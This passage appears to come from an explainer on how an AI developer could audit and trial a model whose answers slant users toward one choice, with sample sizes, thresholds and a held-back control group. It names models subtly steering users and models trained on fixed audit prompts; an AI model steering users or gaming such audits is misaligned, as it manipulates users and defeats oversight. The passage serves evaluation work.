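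The trial takes nine months, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. The results are useful for the next model only if they concern the slant itself. Suppose the effect built up when every answer put leaving first, but not in the half-dose group, where about 75% did. The developer could then set 75% as a provisional limit and audit each new model against it within days. Morrin warns that a fixed set of prompts loses its value once developers train models on it, so each audit should use new questions.

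The developer would also have time before a release to run a two-week trial comparing the new model with a balanced version. With 390 people per group, the trial could detect an immediate effect of 0.20, but not a gradual build-up. The limit of 75% might be too loose for a new model that is more persuasive or remembers more about its users, so the developer has to keep checking after the release.

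To detect a cumulative effect, the developer could hold back the update from a random group of users for six months and survey both groups. When the other group is very large, the held-back group needs only half as many people as it would in an equal split. Detecting a difference of 0.034 without a baseline would take about 6,800 completed surveys from the held-back group. If one user in ten responds, the developer has to hold back the update from 68,000 people, which is practical only for a product with millions of users. Urgent safety fixes would still have to go to everyone.

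If the old version has the same slant as the new one, both groups will shift equally and the comparison will not reveal the effect. The developer should therefore give the held-back group a version whose answers the audit found to be balanced.
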